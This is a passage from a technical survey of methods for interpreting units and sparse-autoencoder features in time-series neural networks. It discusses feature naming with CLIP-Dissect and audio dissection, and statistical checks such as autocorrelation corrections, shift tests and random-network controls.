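A window with centre $\mu$ at hour 20 and width $\sigma$ of three hours has a weight of 0.61 at hour 23 and 0.01 at hour 29. The method computes the centres and widths separately for each patient, so the same feature can appear early in one stay and late in another. Each of the 1,280 features has four possible windows, and the method keeps 128 windows per patient.

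This structure lets a doctor inspect a feature by looking at three variables during the hours when it was active, instead of more than a hundred curves over 48 hours. A separate selector then chooses the windows that matter most for the network's prediction, such as whether the patient will die in hospital.

Yeo and colleagues tested five networks on two large hospital databases, with about 28,600 and 46,100 stays. To measure faithfulness, they ranked a patient's measurements by importance, replaced the most important ones with the closest earlier or later value of the same variable, and recorded how much the prediction changed. A larger change means that the network relies more on the measurements ranked as most important.

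| Network | TI-SAE | Best other method | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| The same, with pretraining | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.007 |

TI-SAE was best on four of the five. Yeo and colleagues attribute its failure on STraTS to that model's design, which mixes information from different variables so thoroughly that the variable weights no longer work.

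The selector's training resembles this test, since it rewards choosing windows whose removal changes the prediction. But the same training applied directly to the hidden states scored only 0.038, so the features contribute too. Removing the variable weights reduced faithfulness by 58 to 75 per cent.

The time windows hardly affected faithfulness, but they made the features more readable. Without the windows and the grouping of variables by organ system, the share of a feature's weight that fell within one system dropped from 91.9 to 36.9 per cent. Yeo and colleagues penalised mixing systems during training, which partly explains the higher figure.

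A language model labeled each feature based on the feature's variables, its time windows and the patient records in which it was most active. Features associated with high mortality received labels such as shock and respiratory failure. Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 labels, with average ratings from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. The ratings show that the labels make medical sense, but a label could still describe its feature badly, for example if the feature also responds to many patients without the condition.

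Much of TI-SAE's success in written explanations also depends on the labels. For 50 patients, a second language model compared explanations based on TI-SAE with those based on integrated gradients, the method Kratzert and colleagues used on river models. It preferred TI-SAE's reasoning about medical concepts in 33 cases and the alternative in 15. Four clinicians also tended to prefer TI-SAE, but they and the language model found little difference in faithfulness. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels, TI-SAE no longer had a clear advantage.

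### Naming features by editing the input

Another way to name a feature is to remove a pattern from the input and see whether the feature's activity changes. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, show how this can go wrong. They studied alpha rhythms, brain waves between 8 and 12 Hz, in two models trained on EEG recordings and one trained on pictures. They tested each model on three datasets at three depths, for a total of 27 combinations.

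Cao and colleagues filtered out the alpha band and measured how much the features' activity changed on average. For comparison, they filtered out an equally wide band from 30 to 34 Hz. Removing alpha had 7.33 times as much effect. But alpha waves are much stronger than waves around 32 Hz, so removing them also changes the recording far more, and the larger effect may not mean that the models have learned about alpha rhythms.

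They then made the two edits equally large. The size of an edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ was

$$D = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

For each recording, they mixed the more strongly changed version with the original until both edits had the same $D$. In one dataset, this typically removed only 12 per cent of the alpha band. The ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42, and in 8 of the 27 combinations alpha no longer had the larger effect. For the model trained on pictures, the average was 1.02, so it responded about equally to both edits.

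The autoencoder's TopK design adds a complication because it keeps a fixed number of features, here 32, at each token. When removing alpha turns off one feature, another must take its place, even if that feature is unrelated to alpha. A change in a feature's activity can therefore be a side effect of this replacement.

Cao and colleagues also used unedited recordings to check the features that had responded most selectively to alpha. An alpha detector's activity should rise with the strength of the rhythm, but the average correlation for these features was −0.07. Their average absolute correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for other equally active features. The selected features have some connection with alpha, but "alpha feature" would be a poor name for most of them.

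### Training the autoencoder again

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second one trained on the same activations may find different features. Duan measured how often this happens by training 450 autoencoders on six heart-trace models, with three random starts for each of five sizes at each of five depths. For every pair of starts, Duan matched the most active features one to one and computed the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when the directions are identical.

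On a set of 100,000 hospital recordings, the average similarity ranged from 0.29 to 0.38 across the six models, so few features had a close counterpart in the next run. The spaces that each run's features covered together overlapped much more, with scores between 0.70 and 0.78. Different runs thus found similar information in the activations but divided it into features differently, just as the sequence 0, 6, 6 can be described as a jump or as a spike on top of a rise.

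TI-SAE was more stable, with a similarity of 0.72 after retraining. Its restrictions on variables and time leave fewer ways to divide the information. However, its hidden states are also much smaller, which makes high similarities easier to reach.

The model whose activations are reconstructed best does not necessarily have the most readable features. In Duan's benchmark, the autoencoders for HuBERT-ECG reconstructed the activations best, but on average 55 per cent of their features were dead. Single features matched clinical measurements best in a different model, ECG-JEPA. It is therefore worth training a few more autoencoders before naming a feature, to check whether each one learns a feature that has nearly the same direction and responds to the same windows.

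## Describing a unit's pattern in words

Clustering produces a typical shape and a sparse autoencoder produces a numbered feature, but someone still has to describe them in words. Image researchers have automated this step with models trained on captioned images, and audio researchers have adapted the method to sound. This method is harder to use on most sensor data because few recordings come with text.

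### Naming image units without masks

CLIP is a pair of networks trained on hundreds of millions of images and their captions, as *TimeSenCLIP* (2025) explains. One network turns images into vectors, the other turns texts into vectors, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. The inner product of an image's vector and a text's vector then measures how well the text fits the image.

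Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use this measure in place of human-drawn masks. Their method has three steps.

1. Take a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words. For every image $i$ and word $j$, compute the fit $P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$, where $I_i$ and $T_j$ are CLIP's vectors.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and average the unit's activation map over each image, which gives one number per image.
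3. Name the unit after the word whose fits across the images best match these numbers.

The candidates are usually the 20,000 most common English words, and changing the list only means editing a text file.

The third step depends heavily on how one measures the match. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the output units of an image classifier, whose correct names are the class names. Cosine similarity found the right name for only 10 per cent of them on average, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly excite the unit. The best measure found 77 per cent. It is a refinement of weighted pointwise mutual information:

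$$\mathrm{wpmi}(t,k) = \log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of images that activate unit $k$ most, $p(t \mid B_k)$ is CLIP's probability that word $t$ fits all of them, and $p(t)$ is the average of this probability over all units in the layer.

The second term penalises words that fit every unit. Suppose a layer has four units with two exciting plots each. CLIP gives "line" a probability of 0.5 for every plot, and "spike" a probability of 0.4 for the two plots of unit 1 and almost 0 for the rest. For unit 1, "line" fits both plots with probability 0.25 and "spike" with probability 0.16. But averaged over the four units, these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.04, so with $\lambda = 1$ "line" scores log 1 = 0 and "spike" scores log 4 ≈ 1.4.

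Two people checked the names of 500 randomly chosen hidden units against the ten images that activated each unit most strongly. The average score was 0.655, where 1 means the name fits most of the images. The names fitted the top 0.1 per cent of images much better than the top 1 or 5 per cent, which often showed only loosely related things.

Some of CLIP-Dissect's errors would be easy to repeat with time series. It called one unit "zebra" when the unit probably detected stripes, and another "underwater" when that unit probably detected blue. The method averages a unit's activity over the whole image, so it does not use where the unit was active. Similarly, a time-series unit that responds to a steep rise could be named after a disease in which steep rises are common.

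Other methods write a phrase instead of choosing a word. MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), learned to do this from people's descriptions of the image regions that excite a unit. For one unit, a person wrote "heads and balloons" and MILAN wrote "Faces of things". Heads and balloons are both round, so the unit may respond to round shapes, which neither phrase mentions. MILAN also needs a large collection of human descriptions, and *CoSy* (2024) points out that this limits its use on other tasks.

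Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, name units without collecting descriptions. One model captions the images that most excite a unit, and a language model suggests five names for what the captions share. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each name, and the method chooses a name partly by how strongly its pictures excite the unit. Crowdworkers rated the chosen names an average of 4.15 out of 5 on one network, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection. The crowdworkers saw only the ten most exciting images for each unit, so a name could get a high rating even if the unit also responds to other things.

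Human descriptions are not a reliable standard either. When Bai and colleagues scored unit names against the human descriptions collected for MILAN, calling every unit "depictions" scored higher than any real method.

### Audio Network Dissection

A sound recording is a time series, and people have words for many sounds. The closest existing example for time series is therefore Audio Network Dissection, which Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) introduced in *AND*. They studied three networks that sort everyday sounds into the 50 classes of the ESC-50 dataset, such as water drops and church bells. One was the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), trained with labels throughout. The other two were versions of BEATs, a model pretrained without labels. All layers of one version were then trained on the 50 classes, but only the last layer of the other was.

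1. An audio-language model, SALMONN, writes a detailed description of every clip. This took about 40 hours on one graphics processor.
2. For each unit, the method finds the five clips with the highest activation and the five with the lowest.
3. A language model, Llama 2, summarises what the descriptions of the five highest clips have in common, and does the same for the five lowest.
4. The method deletes every point in the first summary that closely resembles a point in the second. If both mention a lack of background noise, for example, this cannot explain why the unit responds.
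5. It extracts the words that describe sounds from what remains.

The method can also choose a name from a fixed list, much as CLIP-Dissect does. It compares the candidate names with the written descriptions of the clips. Wu and colleagues tried two other approaches. One used CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, to compare the names directly with the sound, and the other asked Llama 2 to pick a name. The table shows how many output units each approach named correctly.

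| Network | Test accuracy on sounds | Written descriptions | CLAP | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 95.0% | 100% | 96% | 72% |
| BEATs, all layers trained | 89.75% | 76% | 74% | 52% |
| BEATs, last layer trained | 84.75% | 58% | 46% | 16% |

For the first two approaches, these figures use the best of five similarity measures. On AST, written descriptions gave 100 per cent with one measure and 2 per cent with another. Hidden units have no known correct names, so nobody can pick the best measure for them this way.

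For hidden units, Wu and colleagues rated the results themselves because crowdworkers' answers were unsatisfactory. Across 120 units of AST, the summaries averaged 3.49 out of 5, names chosen through written descriptions averaged 3.24, and names chosen through CLAP averaged 2.73.

The five clips that activated one unit most were church bells, an alarm clock, a creaking door and two recordings of clapping. The summary mentioned a croaking frog, presumably because SALMONN had misdescribed the door, and added that the clips would suit video games. The names from the list were "bell-ringers crucifying" and "steam rushing". A person who listened to the clips might have started by noting that most contain repeated sharp sounds.

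Wu and colleagues also removed units to see whether the names predicted what the network would lose. For each of the 50 classes, they removed all units named after it and measured how much the network's confidence changed for that class and for the others. These are the averages for AST:

| Units removed | Average number | Change for the named class | Change for other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class appears in the summary | 2,808 | −10.73 | −6.83 |
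| Class chosen through written descriptions | 3,317 | −7.18 | −7.41 |
| Class chosen through CLAP | 3,317 | −4.19 | −4.03 |
| Random units | 3,000 | −13.52 | −13.48 |

Only the summaries picked out units that mattered more for the named class than for the others. The approach that had named every output unit correctly showed no such effect in the hidden layers, so success on output units is a poor guide to the quality of hidden-unit names. One likely reason is that this approach gave every hidden unit the three best-matching classes, even if none of them fitted. The summaries' effect was smaller in the other networks, with a difference of 1.49 in the fully trained BEATs and 0.10 in the version with only its last layer trained.

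A description can be correct but so general that it hardly distinguishes one unit from another. Wu and colleagues found that the clips that excited AST units described as "loud" did have larger amplitudes on average, but the word appeared for 22,612 of the model's 55,346 units (41 per cent).

*AR&D* (Faisal, Huy and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar procedure to the sparse features of an audio-language model. Experts rated the names of these features 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names of ordinary units. The method keeps only the 5,000 features whose clips are most alike, so names for typical features might score lower.

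To choose clips, Faisal and colleagues score each one by multiplying the feature's average activation by the share of tokens where it is active. Over ten tokens, a single value of 10 and ten values of 1 both average 1, but they score 0.1 and 1. The score favours sustained sounds, so the maximum activation is a better choice for brief events.

Sound also seems harder to describe than text. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests automatically generated feature names on examples that the naming model had not seen. The names reached an AUROC of 0.921 for features that respond to text but only 0.653 for features that respond to audio (guessing gives 0.5). *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes features through measurable acoustic properties instead, citing the weakness of current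 audio-understanding models as a reason.

### Pairing sensor data with text

Photographs often come with captions, but recordings from a watch or an engine rarely do. Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025), in *SensorLM*, therefore wrote a program to generate captions for 59.7 million hours of data from smartwatches and fitness trackers. The captions have three levels:

- Statistical captions give the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of each signal.
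- Structural captions describe trends, spikes and drops that the program detects.
- Semantic captions give the times of activities and sleep, along with moods that people logged.

A model trained on these pairs could describe hidden units in words, but its words for shapes would only restate what the program had already measured, so it would be simpler to correlate the unit with the measured slope directly. The activities and moods add information, but the data have only one value per minute, so they cannot help name a unit that responds to a single footfall.

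The match between series and text is also weak. In *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, Yashwante and Yu (2026) took models trained on series, images or text and trained small extra layers to align their vectors. Matching pairs then had a higher cosine similarity than non-matching pairs, by 0.72 for series and plots but only 0.57 for series and captions. On average, only 8 per cent of an example's nearest neighbours were the same for series and captions. Such a model might separate a rise from a fall but confuse an abrupt rise with a gradual one. Training on captions with twice as much information did not help.

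Several studies pair time series with text for purposes other than naming hidden units. *UniCast* (2025) and *Teaching Time Series to See and Speak* (2025) use the text to improve forecasts, and *Retrieving Time-Series Differences Using Natural Language Queries* (2025) uses it for search.

### Showing plots to a language model

Plots suit time series better than text does, so one could plot the windows that excite a unit and ask a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, to describe them. Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) found in *CaTS-Bench* that such models made little use of the curve. Removing the plot hardly changed the captions that most models wrote, and the models' attention went mainly to titles and axis labels. People asked to choose the plot that matched a series and its caption were almost always right, while every model scored close to chance. The benchmark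 left out questions that one of the earlier models could answer, which made it harder, and newer models may well do better.

In the same study, one of the models, QwenVL, stated the mean of a series correctly about half the time, but 98.5 per cent of the time when it could write and run code. This suggests that a program should measure the height, slope and duration of the windows, and the language model should only put the results into words.

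The heart-trace study by Duan and colleagues comes closest to this. They give a language model the stretches of the trace that activate a sparse feature most strongly, with a summary of where and when the feature is active. They withhold the automatic report that comes with each recording, so the model has to describe the waveform instead of copying a diagnosis. They leave out features that are rarely active, almost constant or spread over many leads, and test each description by using it to predict activations in new recordings. TI-SAE's labels for hospital records also come from a language model. Both methods name sparse features, not single units.

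### Wording the description

A good description starts with what one can measure: the shape, its size, how long it lasts and which variable it occurs in. The filter −1, 2, −1 shows why. In a heart-trace network, someone might call it a heartbeat detector, because the sharp peak of each beat excites it. But other spikes, such as electrical interference, excite it too. A full record could look like this:

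| Item | Description |
|---|---|
| Shape | A value above the average of its two neighbours |
| Size | The output is twice the difference, after normalisation |
| Duration | Three time steps |
| Variable | The only signal in the data |
| Where it occurs | Spikes, the first step after a jump up, the last step before a jump down, both sides of a dip |
| No response | Constant levels, straight trends, the bottom of a dip |
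| Domain name | None yet |

Ordinary words are enough to describe the shape of a unit's pattern. *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (2025) includes "rise", "fall", "abrupt", "gradual" and "steady" in its word list, and similar words would be sensible candidates here. The description should also include numbers where possible, because "abrupt" could mean a hundredth of a second in a heart trace and a week in a river record. If a unit's windows fall into several groups, each group needs its own description.

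The entry for "no response" needs care. Audio Network Dissection uses the clips with the lowest activation, but a unit with ReLU may be exactly zero at most positions, which makes the choice of the lowest five arbitrary. Windows that closely resemble those that activate the unit but leave it inactive are more informative. Bai and colleagues describe FALCON, an image method that uses pictures of this kind. If a unit responds when the signal rises by 2 in 10 steps but not when it rises by 2 in 50 steps, the description should include the speed of the rise.

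If a language model writes the description, its instructions also need to allow the answer "no common pattern", which may be right for many hidden units. *UniCast* gives its model a similar instruction, to say when the evidence for a trend or a repeating pattern is weak.

A description of a unit's pattern ends with the domain term, such as "heartbeat", and the evidence for it. "A sharp peak, which coincided with a heartbeat in 18 of 20 windows" is more useful than "heartbeat unit", because a cardiologist can look at the other two windows and decide whether to keep the term.

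## Testing whether an interpretation is correct

The easiest way to test a description of a unit, such as "a value above the average of its two neighbours", is to check whether it predicts the unit's activations in recordings that were not used to write it. A description can pass this test even if it describes something that only tends to occur alongside the pattern the unit detects. A stronger test is to build inputs that contain the described pattern, and similar inputs that lack it, and compare the unit's activations. Even if the description is correct, the network may not use the unit, so finding out whether it does requires removing the unit and measuring how the network's output changes.

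### Predicting activations on new recordings

To compare a description with a unit, a person or program marks every time step where the described pattern occurs and scores how well the marks match the unit's activity. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that nearly all published evaluations have this form, whether the marks come from labels, crowdworkers or another model. The evaluations differ mainly in the score they use, and many common scores do not distinguish a correct description from a poor one.

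Suppose the filter −1, 2, −1 is above its threshold at 500 of 10,000 time steps, half of them spikes and half jumps. Three descriptions would score as follows:

| Description | Steps it covers | Share of active steps it covers | Share of covered steps that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 250 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spike or jump | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sudden change | 2,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

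Checking a description against only the windows that activate the unit most measures the share of active steps that the description covers. "Sudden change" gets a perfect score on this measure, although the unit stays inactive for three-quarters of sudden changes. Crowdworkers who rate a name against a unit's top images measure the same thing, so their ratings favour names that are too general. Measuring only the share of covered steps that are active favours names that are too specific, such as "spike", which gets a perfect score.

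Oikarinen and colleagues based two sanity checks on these two faults. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of a correct description's marks, and the extra labels test adds random marks until there are twice as many. A good score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on units from eight image and language settings and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

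| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs covered | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of covered inputs active | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUROC, using the unit to detect the concept | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen from the most exciting | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

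Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures come from rare patterns. If a unit is active at one step in 1,000, a correct description still agrees with it at 99.95 per cent of steps after losing half its marks, so accuracy hardly changes.

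The AUROC result matters for the heart-trace features in the section on sparse autoencoders, because Duan and colleagues scored those features by AUROC. Suppose a feature responds equally to two rare conditions, each present in 1 per cent of recordings. Its AUROC for either condition alone is about 0.995, so it would look like a nearly perfect detector of that condition even though half of the recordings that activate it have the other one.

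Oikarinen and colleagues also compared measures on units whose correct names they knew, such as the output units of classifiers. Correlation was best at ranking correct names above wrong ones. Cosine similarity came close, but it is less dependable because adding a constant to the unit's activations changes it.

The test data have to be separate from the data used to write the description. For time series, this means separate recordings, and preferably separate people. Neighbouring windows overlap so much that a random split would put near-copies of the same event in both sets.

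### How often unit labels are wrong

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how reliable unit labels are. They studied the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a scene-recognition network. An earlier procedure had labelled the units with categories chosen from about two million on Wikipedia. For each label, they collected images with and without the object and counted how often the unit was active. The thresholds in the table are shares of the unit's highest recorded activation.

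| Label | Units | Active with the object | Active without it | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 together | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The unit for central reservations, the strips that divide motorways, was active on almost every image that showed one, and on 85 per cent of images that did not. Raising the activation threshold removes most of these false alarms but also misses more of the real objects. Requiring three units to be active at once also reduces false alarms, which fits the idea that networks spread information over several units.

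These figures understate how often the labels are wrong. The buffet unit's 12.4 per cent is the chance that an image without a buffet activates it, but Dalal and colleagues treat it as the chance that a buffet detection is wrong. If one image in 100 shows a buffet and the unit detects every one of them, about 92 per cent of its activations come from images without a buffet. On a second set of images, at the same threshold, the buffet unit's false alarm rate rose to 25.8 per cent, while the central reservation unit's fell to 34.3 per cent.

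The same difficulty arises with a time-series unit that responds to a rare event, such as a premature heartbeat. Its description should therefore include the share of its activations that contain the event, measured on recordings where the event is as rare as it is in practice.

### Matches that arise by chance

Comparing 64 units with 10 signal properties requires 640 tests. Even if no unit is related to any property, about 32 pairs will appear significant at the 5 per cent level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and here requires a p-value below about 0.00008.

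*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) applied this correction to TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables. It searched the model's 2,304 units for ones that respond to a single kind of diagnosis in hospital data. The best pair of unit and diagnosis passed in only two of four prediction tasks. Ranking first is not evidence by itself, because some unit always ranks first. In one of the two tasks where the best pair failed, the unit matched transport accidents better than the other 2,303 units did, but the corrected p-value was 1.00.

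Time series have a further problem, because successive values are similar and so provide less evidence than their number suggests. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give a formula that Bartlett derived in 1935 for the number of independent points to which two series are equivalent:

$$\hat N = N\,\frac{1-\rho_x\rho_y}{1+\rho_x\rho_y}$$

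Here $N$ is the length of the series, and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are their lag-one autocorrelations, the correlation of each series with itself one step later. The formula assumes that each value depends directly only on the one before it. With 1,000 points and autocorrelations of 0.95,

$$\hat N = 1000 \times \frac{1-0.9025}{1+0.9025} \approx 51$$

With 1,000 independent points, a correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level if it reaches about 0.06. With 51, it has to reach about 0.28. If we use the 0.06 cut-off when there are only 51 independent points, roughly two-thirds of unrelated pairs pass, which makes about 420 false matches in 640 tests instead of 32. Correcting for both the number of independent points and the number of tests raises the cut-off to about 0.52.

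Longer recordings help, but faster sampling does not. If a sensor records the same process ten times as often, it produces 10,000 points, but the autocorrelation rises to about 0.995 and the formula still gives 51. Hidden units add further autocorrelation because neighbouring nodes share most of their input. Even on pure noise, a filter that averages 20 steps produces a series with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95.

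Afyouni and colleagues demonstrated the effect with brain scans. They correlated the activity of one brain region in one person with that of 114 regions in a different person, where any match must be a coincidence. Without a correction, about 35 per cent of the regions appeared significantly correlated. Their correction, which uses the autocorrelation at many lags, reduced this to 2.6 per cent.

The same problem affects general guarantees about unit names. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a score measured on $n$ examples can be from its true value. When one searches through $|C|$ candidate names and uses accuracy as the score, then with probability $1-\delta$ every measured score lies within

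$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.055 for 10 names and 0.073 for 1,000 names, so a longer list costs surprisingly little. But the proof requires independent examples. If 1,000 time steps are worth only 51, the limit for 10 names grows to 0.24. For IoU, $n$ counts only the examples where the unit is active or the concept is present, so rare patterns need far more data.

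Yan and colleagues also propose checking whether a name depends on the particular data by randomly resampling the dataset with replacement and naming the unit again, 100 times. If "spike" wins 60 times and "jump" 38 times, both names belong in the report. A time-series study should resample whole recordings instead of single steps, to preserve the autocorrelation within each recording. A stable name can still be wrong, for example if the right name was never among the candidates.

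### Shuffled and shifted targets

A common way to estimate how high a correlation can get by chance is to shuffle the time steps of one series and recompute the correlation. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, explain that shuffling destroys the autocorrelation, which makes the estimate too low. In the example above, the shuffled correlations would mostly lie within 0.06 of zero, while correlations between real but unrelated series often reach 0.2. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) reports the same problem for random walks.

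Another idea is prewhitening, which first removes the autocorrelation by fitting a model to each series. According to *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020), this does not solve the problem when data are limited.

Shifting one series in time keeps its autocorrelation. If the values that fall off one end return at the other, however, the series gets an artificial jump where its ends meet. Yuan and Shou avoid this by cutting $r$ steps from both ends of one series and sliding the other past it, from $r$ steps early to $r$ steps late. If $B$ of these alignments, including the true one, give a correlation at least as high as the true one, the test uses

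$$u = \frac{B}{r+1}$$

like a p-value. There are $2r+1$ alignments, but dividing by that number would overstate the evidence because neighbouring shifts are almost identical. The result holds for any measure of correlation, provided that the statistical behaviour of the sliding series does not change over time.

The smallest possible value of $u$ is $1/(r+1)$. To pass after a correction for 640 tests, $r$ must be at least 12,799, so the recording needs more than 25,598 steps, but the gesture recordings have 945. With many short recordings, a better test is to correlate the unit's activations in one recording with the property in another, and check whether the correlations within recordings are clearly higher. This also accounts for shared timing, because if everyone starts the gesture at the same moment, the mismatched pairs will correlate too.

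These controls suit quantities that come from a source other than the network's input, such as snow depth. They are much too easy to pass when a program computes the property from that input. For example, a filter with the random weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 outputs about 1.1 times the current level of a slowly changing series. Its output therefore has a real, almost perfect correlation with the level and would pass any shift test, even though the filter was never trained.

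### Untrained and retrained networks

A network of the same design with random weights can serve as a control. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* uses one to test whether units learned to track the power of brain rhythms. It correlates the units' outputs with that power in both networks, then subtracts the absolute correlations in the untrained network from those in the trained one. The differences grew with depth, and in the deepest layers they were distributed across the scalp much like the rhythms that distinguish the movements being decoded. The deeper units had therefore learned something about these rhythms that the network's design did not provide.

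Features from sparse autoencoders also need this control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with up to about seven billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then tested whether the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In many cases, especially in the larger models, features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained models.

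The descriptions of the random copies' features may have been true. Many of these features responded to one or a few specific words, which is easy to describe and requires no learning. The equivalent in a time-series network might be a feature that responds to high values. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. A description can fit a feature and score well even if the network learned nothing, which a comparison with an untrained network can reveal.

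*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model, either by fixing parts of it at random values or by keeping its directions close to their initial values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 in a test that edits the model's behaviour. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72.

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which Mishra used on Chronos, found 43 per cent. Nearly all the directions the autoencoders found were common, so a feature dictionary for heart traces could reconstruct the signal well and still have no feature for a rare arrhythmia.

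Retraining the network from a different random start tests whether the task reliably produces such a unit. With 64 units and a 5 per cent cut-off, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one unrelated unit matches a given property, so a "slope unit" would be expected in every run by chance alone. A unit should count as recurring only if it passes a cut-off corrected for the number of units tested in each run and the input windows that excite it look alike across runs. If the unit does not recur, its description may still be correct for the one network that has it.

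Comparisons between units should also allow for how often each is active. The expected IoU between a unit and a pattern is about 0.18 if each occupies a random 30 per cent of the time steps, but about 0.03 if each occupies a random 5 per cent. A unit that is often active can therefore score higher than a more selective one without responding to the pattern. Comparing it with units that are active equally often, or giving every unit the same share of active steps, removes this advantage.

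### Inputs with the pattern and near misses

Held-out recordings cannot separate patterns that always occur together, but an experimenter can. For the filter −1, 2, −1, one might start with a flat line and add a single change of size 3:

| Input | Highest output |
|---|---|
| Spike, one step long | 6 |
| Plateau, two steps long | 3 |
| Jump up | 3 |
| Dip, one step long | 3 |
| Steady rise throughout | 0 |

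With a threshold of 4, only the spike activates the unit, so the label "spike detector" looks right. If all the changes are twice as large, the plateau, jump and dip each raise the unit's value to 6 and activate it too. Near misses therefore need to be tested at several sizes, and reporting the unit's value is more informative than reporting whether it passed the threshold. For a deeper unit, adding the patterns to real recordings is again better.

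Built inputs are useful for showing that a description is too broad, since they reveal cases where the pattern leaves the unit inactive. They are less useful for showing that it is too narrow, because an experimenter who builds only spikes won't find out whether the unit also responds to jumps. Oikarinen and colleagues identify a related problem with image tests that compare generated pictures of a concept with ordinary pictures, some of which also contain the concept. They suggest using generated inputs to measure how often the concept activates the unit, and existing data to measure how much of the unit's activity the concept covers. With time series, the second measurement is easier if the description is a formula, since a program can then check every step of the real recordings.

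One can also test an interpretation by editing a pattern already in a recording. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* adds such a test to its correlation analysis, changing the strength of each frequency at each electrode and measuring how the network's predictions change. The predictions were most sensitive to changes in the alpha, beta and gamma bands, which earlier research had linked to movement. To test a description of a single unit, one would measure that unit's activation instead of the prediction.

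The results describe the network and not necessarily the brain. Stronger alpha waves on the right side of the head made the network more likely to predict a right-hand movement, but this does not mean that moving the right hand strengthens those waves. The network may use signals from the right side to cancel noise that both sides share.

### Perturbing the rest of the recording

Cho and colleagues tested CPHAP by leaving a unit's exciting windows intact and altering the rest of the recording. If the windows contain the input that determines the unit's activations, those activations should change little. On the gesture data, they altered 20 to 100 per cent of the remaining points by replacing them with Gaussian noise (random numbers from a normal distribution), reversing their signs, or setting them to zero.

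The evaluation compared CPHAP with two alternatives. One preserved the same number of points as CPHAP, but chose them for their high LRP relevance scores. The other, called "random", preserved no points. The table shows how much less, in per cent, the activations changed with CPHAP than with each alternative.

| Noise | Compared with | 20% disturbed | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
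| Gaussian | Random | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Gaussian | Relevance scores | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Reversed signs | Random | 17.3 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Reversed signs | Relevance scores | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Zeros | Random | 20.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Zeros | Relevance scores | 5.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

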